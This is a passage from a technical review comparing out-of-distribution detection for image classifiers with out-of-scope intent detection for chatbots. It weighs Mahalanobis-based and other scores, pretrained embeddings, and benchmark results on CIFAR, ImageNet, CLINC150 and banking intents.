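Newer pretrained models also depend less on fine-tuning. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, reached 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with DINOv3-L, an image model they did not fine-tune. The Vision Transformer in Ren and colleagues' test reached 79.9% without fine-tuning. Similarly, the largest untuned LLaMA model did almost as well on held-out banking intents as a much smaller fine-tuned one.

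The embeddings usually matter more than the score computed from them. With normalized Mahalanobis distance, the share of near images accepted ranged from 28.7% to 71.8% across Müller and Hein's 44 models. Averaged over the models, the share ranged only from 52.9% to 69.5% across 15 of their 16 scores, and the other score failed on nearly every model. On CLINC150, too, switching from word counts to RoBERTa raised AUROC more than switching from softmax probability to Mahalanobis distance.

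Barkley and colleagues report that the choice of detector becomes almost irrelevant as the pretrained model improves. They compared a single Mahalanobis distance to all the familiar data with ReSCOPED, a small diffusion model that estimates whether an embedding's immediate surroundings are typical. The performance gap nearly closed in the largest image and language models.

That conclusion rests on two detectors and on models without fine-tuning. Müller and Hein found that the choice of score can still matter a lot for a strong fine-tuned classifier. One that was 87% accurate on ImageNet accepted 40.7% of near images with the best score and 69.8% with ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

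With both images and text, distance scores also have their largest advantage over softmax probability on far inputs. In Müller and Hein's results, ordinary Mahalanobis distance averaged 15 points better than softmax probability on far images but only 3 points better on near ones. Nearest-neighbor distance was better than softmax probability on far images and worse on near ones. In Baran and colleagues' test on news headlines, nearest-neighbor distance had a larger advantage on tweets than on headlines from unfamiliar classes.

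### Image methods tried on intents

Relative Mahalanobis distance has been tested directly on intents. As shown above, it brought a gain before fine-tuning and a small loss afterward. Ren and colleagues call CLINC150 a near benchmark, but they used all of its out-of-scope queries, which include both near and far ones.

Talur and colleagues tried gradient norm, a score from image research based on the size of the gradient an input produces in the model. With five examples per intent on CLINC150, it scored 94.9%, about the same as energy at 95.0%. It did worse on Snips, where the out-of-scope queries come from held-out intents. With ten examples per intent, its AUROC was 85.7%, compared with 89.3% for softmax probability and 90.7% for Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage. To catch 95% of out-of-scope queries, it had to reject 51% of in-scope ones, compared with 33% for softmax probability. Results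 on Snips varied widely between runs, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Barkley and colleagues ran both of their detectors on CLINC150. With an untuned BERT, ReSCOPED did better there, but Mahalanobis distance did better on a test that used text from other sources. As with images, neither method was best on every test when the pretrained model was weak.

The closest example for normalization is *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, which normalizes each request's embedding and measures a simplified Mahalanobis distance to several centers per intent. Its high out-of-scope scores on held-out banking intents also reflect the multiple centers and the choice of encoder, so they do not isolate the effect of normalization.

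Normalization may make little difference to a fine-tuned RoBERTa model. Podolskiy and colleagues found that the lengths of its 150 class means had a standard deviation of only about 1% of their average, compared with 6% for a convolutional network. In this respect, RoBERTa resembles the Vision Transformer that did not benefit from normalization. But these figures describe class means, and the vectors for individual queries could vary more in length, especially for unsupported queries.

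None of these experiments gives separate results for near out-of-scope queries, and no one appears to have published a test of relative Mahalanobis distance or Mahalanobis++ on such queries alone. Zhang and colleagues already created suitable datasets by removing banking and credit card intents that were easily confused with those they kept. Both methods need only the embeddings of an existing classifier, so the test would take little compute.

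### What requests make possible

Developers can describe in words what an assistant supports, and image classifiers can use words too, but the available results for images are more limited. Fort and colleagues used CLIP, a model that places images and captions in the same embedding space, to compare each photograph with class names. Using only the CIFAR-100 class names gave an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names as alternatives raised it to 94.7%, but this required knowing which classes to reject.

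Another way of creating the alternatives, putting "the opposite of" before each CIFAR-100 name, gave only 61.4%. CLIP evidently did not treat the phrase as an instruction to exclude everything else. On the 655 images from ImageNet, image-text models given only the familiar names accepted at least 87% of the unfamiliar images. A language model can be given a limit directly, for example that the assistant shows the current balance but cannot set up alerts, though it may still apply the limit badly. Current models that accept both images and text might be able to follow similar limits for images.

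Researchers can also vary shared words and shared meaning separately. They have hidden the words that two banking intents have in common, and asked ChatGPT for unrelated questions that contain an intent's usual words. Ming and colleagues did something similar with images by showing a bird classifier scenes of land and water with no birds. But writing an unrelated question that contains the word "balance" is much easier than photographing something unrelated that keeps one chosen feature of a cat.

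People make near out-of-scope requests in ordinary use, without trying to confuse the chatbot, as the customer did who asked a mattress shop how it would deliver during lockdown. Researchers assembled the image sets described here from existing collections, so the sets don't record what people submit to a working classifier. Tests on them can show that a detector fails on near images, but not how often such images would come up in use.

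Intent lists can also contain unusually many similar classes. CIFAR-100 ranges from mammals to household devices, while BANKING77 has 77 intents for banking alone, and detection gets harder as a list grows. ImageNet also has areas with many similar classes, such as dog breeds, and many of Rozumnyi and colleagues' images fall in areas like these. But ImageNet's classes describe visible things, whereas two banking intents may differ only in whether the customer wants an amount or a date.

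### Why the scores cannot share a ranking

In Ren and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance after fine-tuning reached 94.4% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and 97.9% on CLINC150. The higher score on CLINC150 doesn't show that unsupported requests are easier to detect than unfamiliar photographs.

Photographs and requests have no common scale for nearness, so nobody can say whether a truck is as close to a pickup truck as a bill's due date is to its amount. Even the usual labels "near" and "far" can mislead, since Fort and colleagues' detector did worse on the Places365 scenes than on CIFAR-10, the standard near test. Embeddings do not supply a scale, because two requests can have nearly identical embeddings in one model and quite different ones in another. For bacterial DNA, Fort and colleagues had an independent measure, the genetic distance from each unfamiliar class to the nearest familiar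 one, and detection with their pretrained model tended to improve as that distance grew.

The number and breadth of the familiar classes also affect detection. Fort and colleagues measured an AUROC of 96.2% when the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 were familiar and the ten of CIFAR-10 were not. When they swapped the two sets and kept the same type of model, AUROC rose to 98.5%.

Pretraining data complicate the comparison further. Of two Vision Transformers with nearly equal accuracy on CIFAR-100, the one pretrained with labels scored 93.1% on the near test and the one pretrained without them scored 88.8%. ImageNet-21k probably contains many cats and trucks, so the models may have already seen the "unfamiliar" classes during pretraining. Language models may likewise have seen CLINC150.

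Label errors also limit the maximum AUROC by different amounts on ImageNet and CLINC150. The 655 mislabeled images make up 1.3% of ImageNet's validation set. By the formula given earlier, leaving them among the familiar images would limit a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 99.3%. The nine known errors in CLINC150 lower the maximum much less, but nobody has checked that dataset as thoroughly.

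Comparing two methods on the same test is safer, because the classes and label errors are the same for both. Even then, the size of a gain depends on how well the model already performs. Relative Mahalanobis distance added 16.5 points to an untuned BERT on CLINC150, but after fine-tuning only about 2 points were left to gain.
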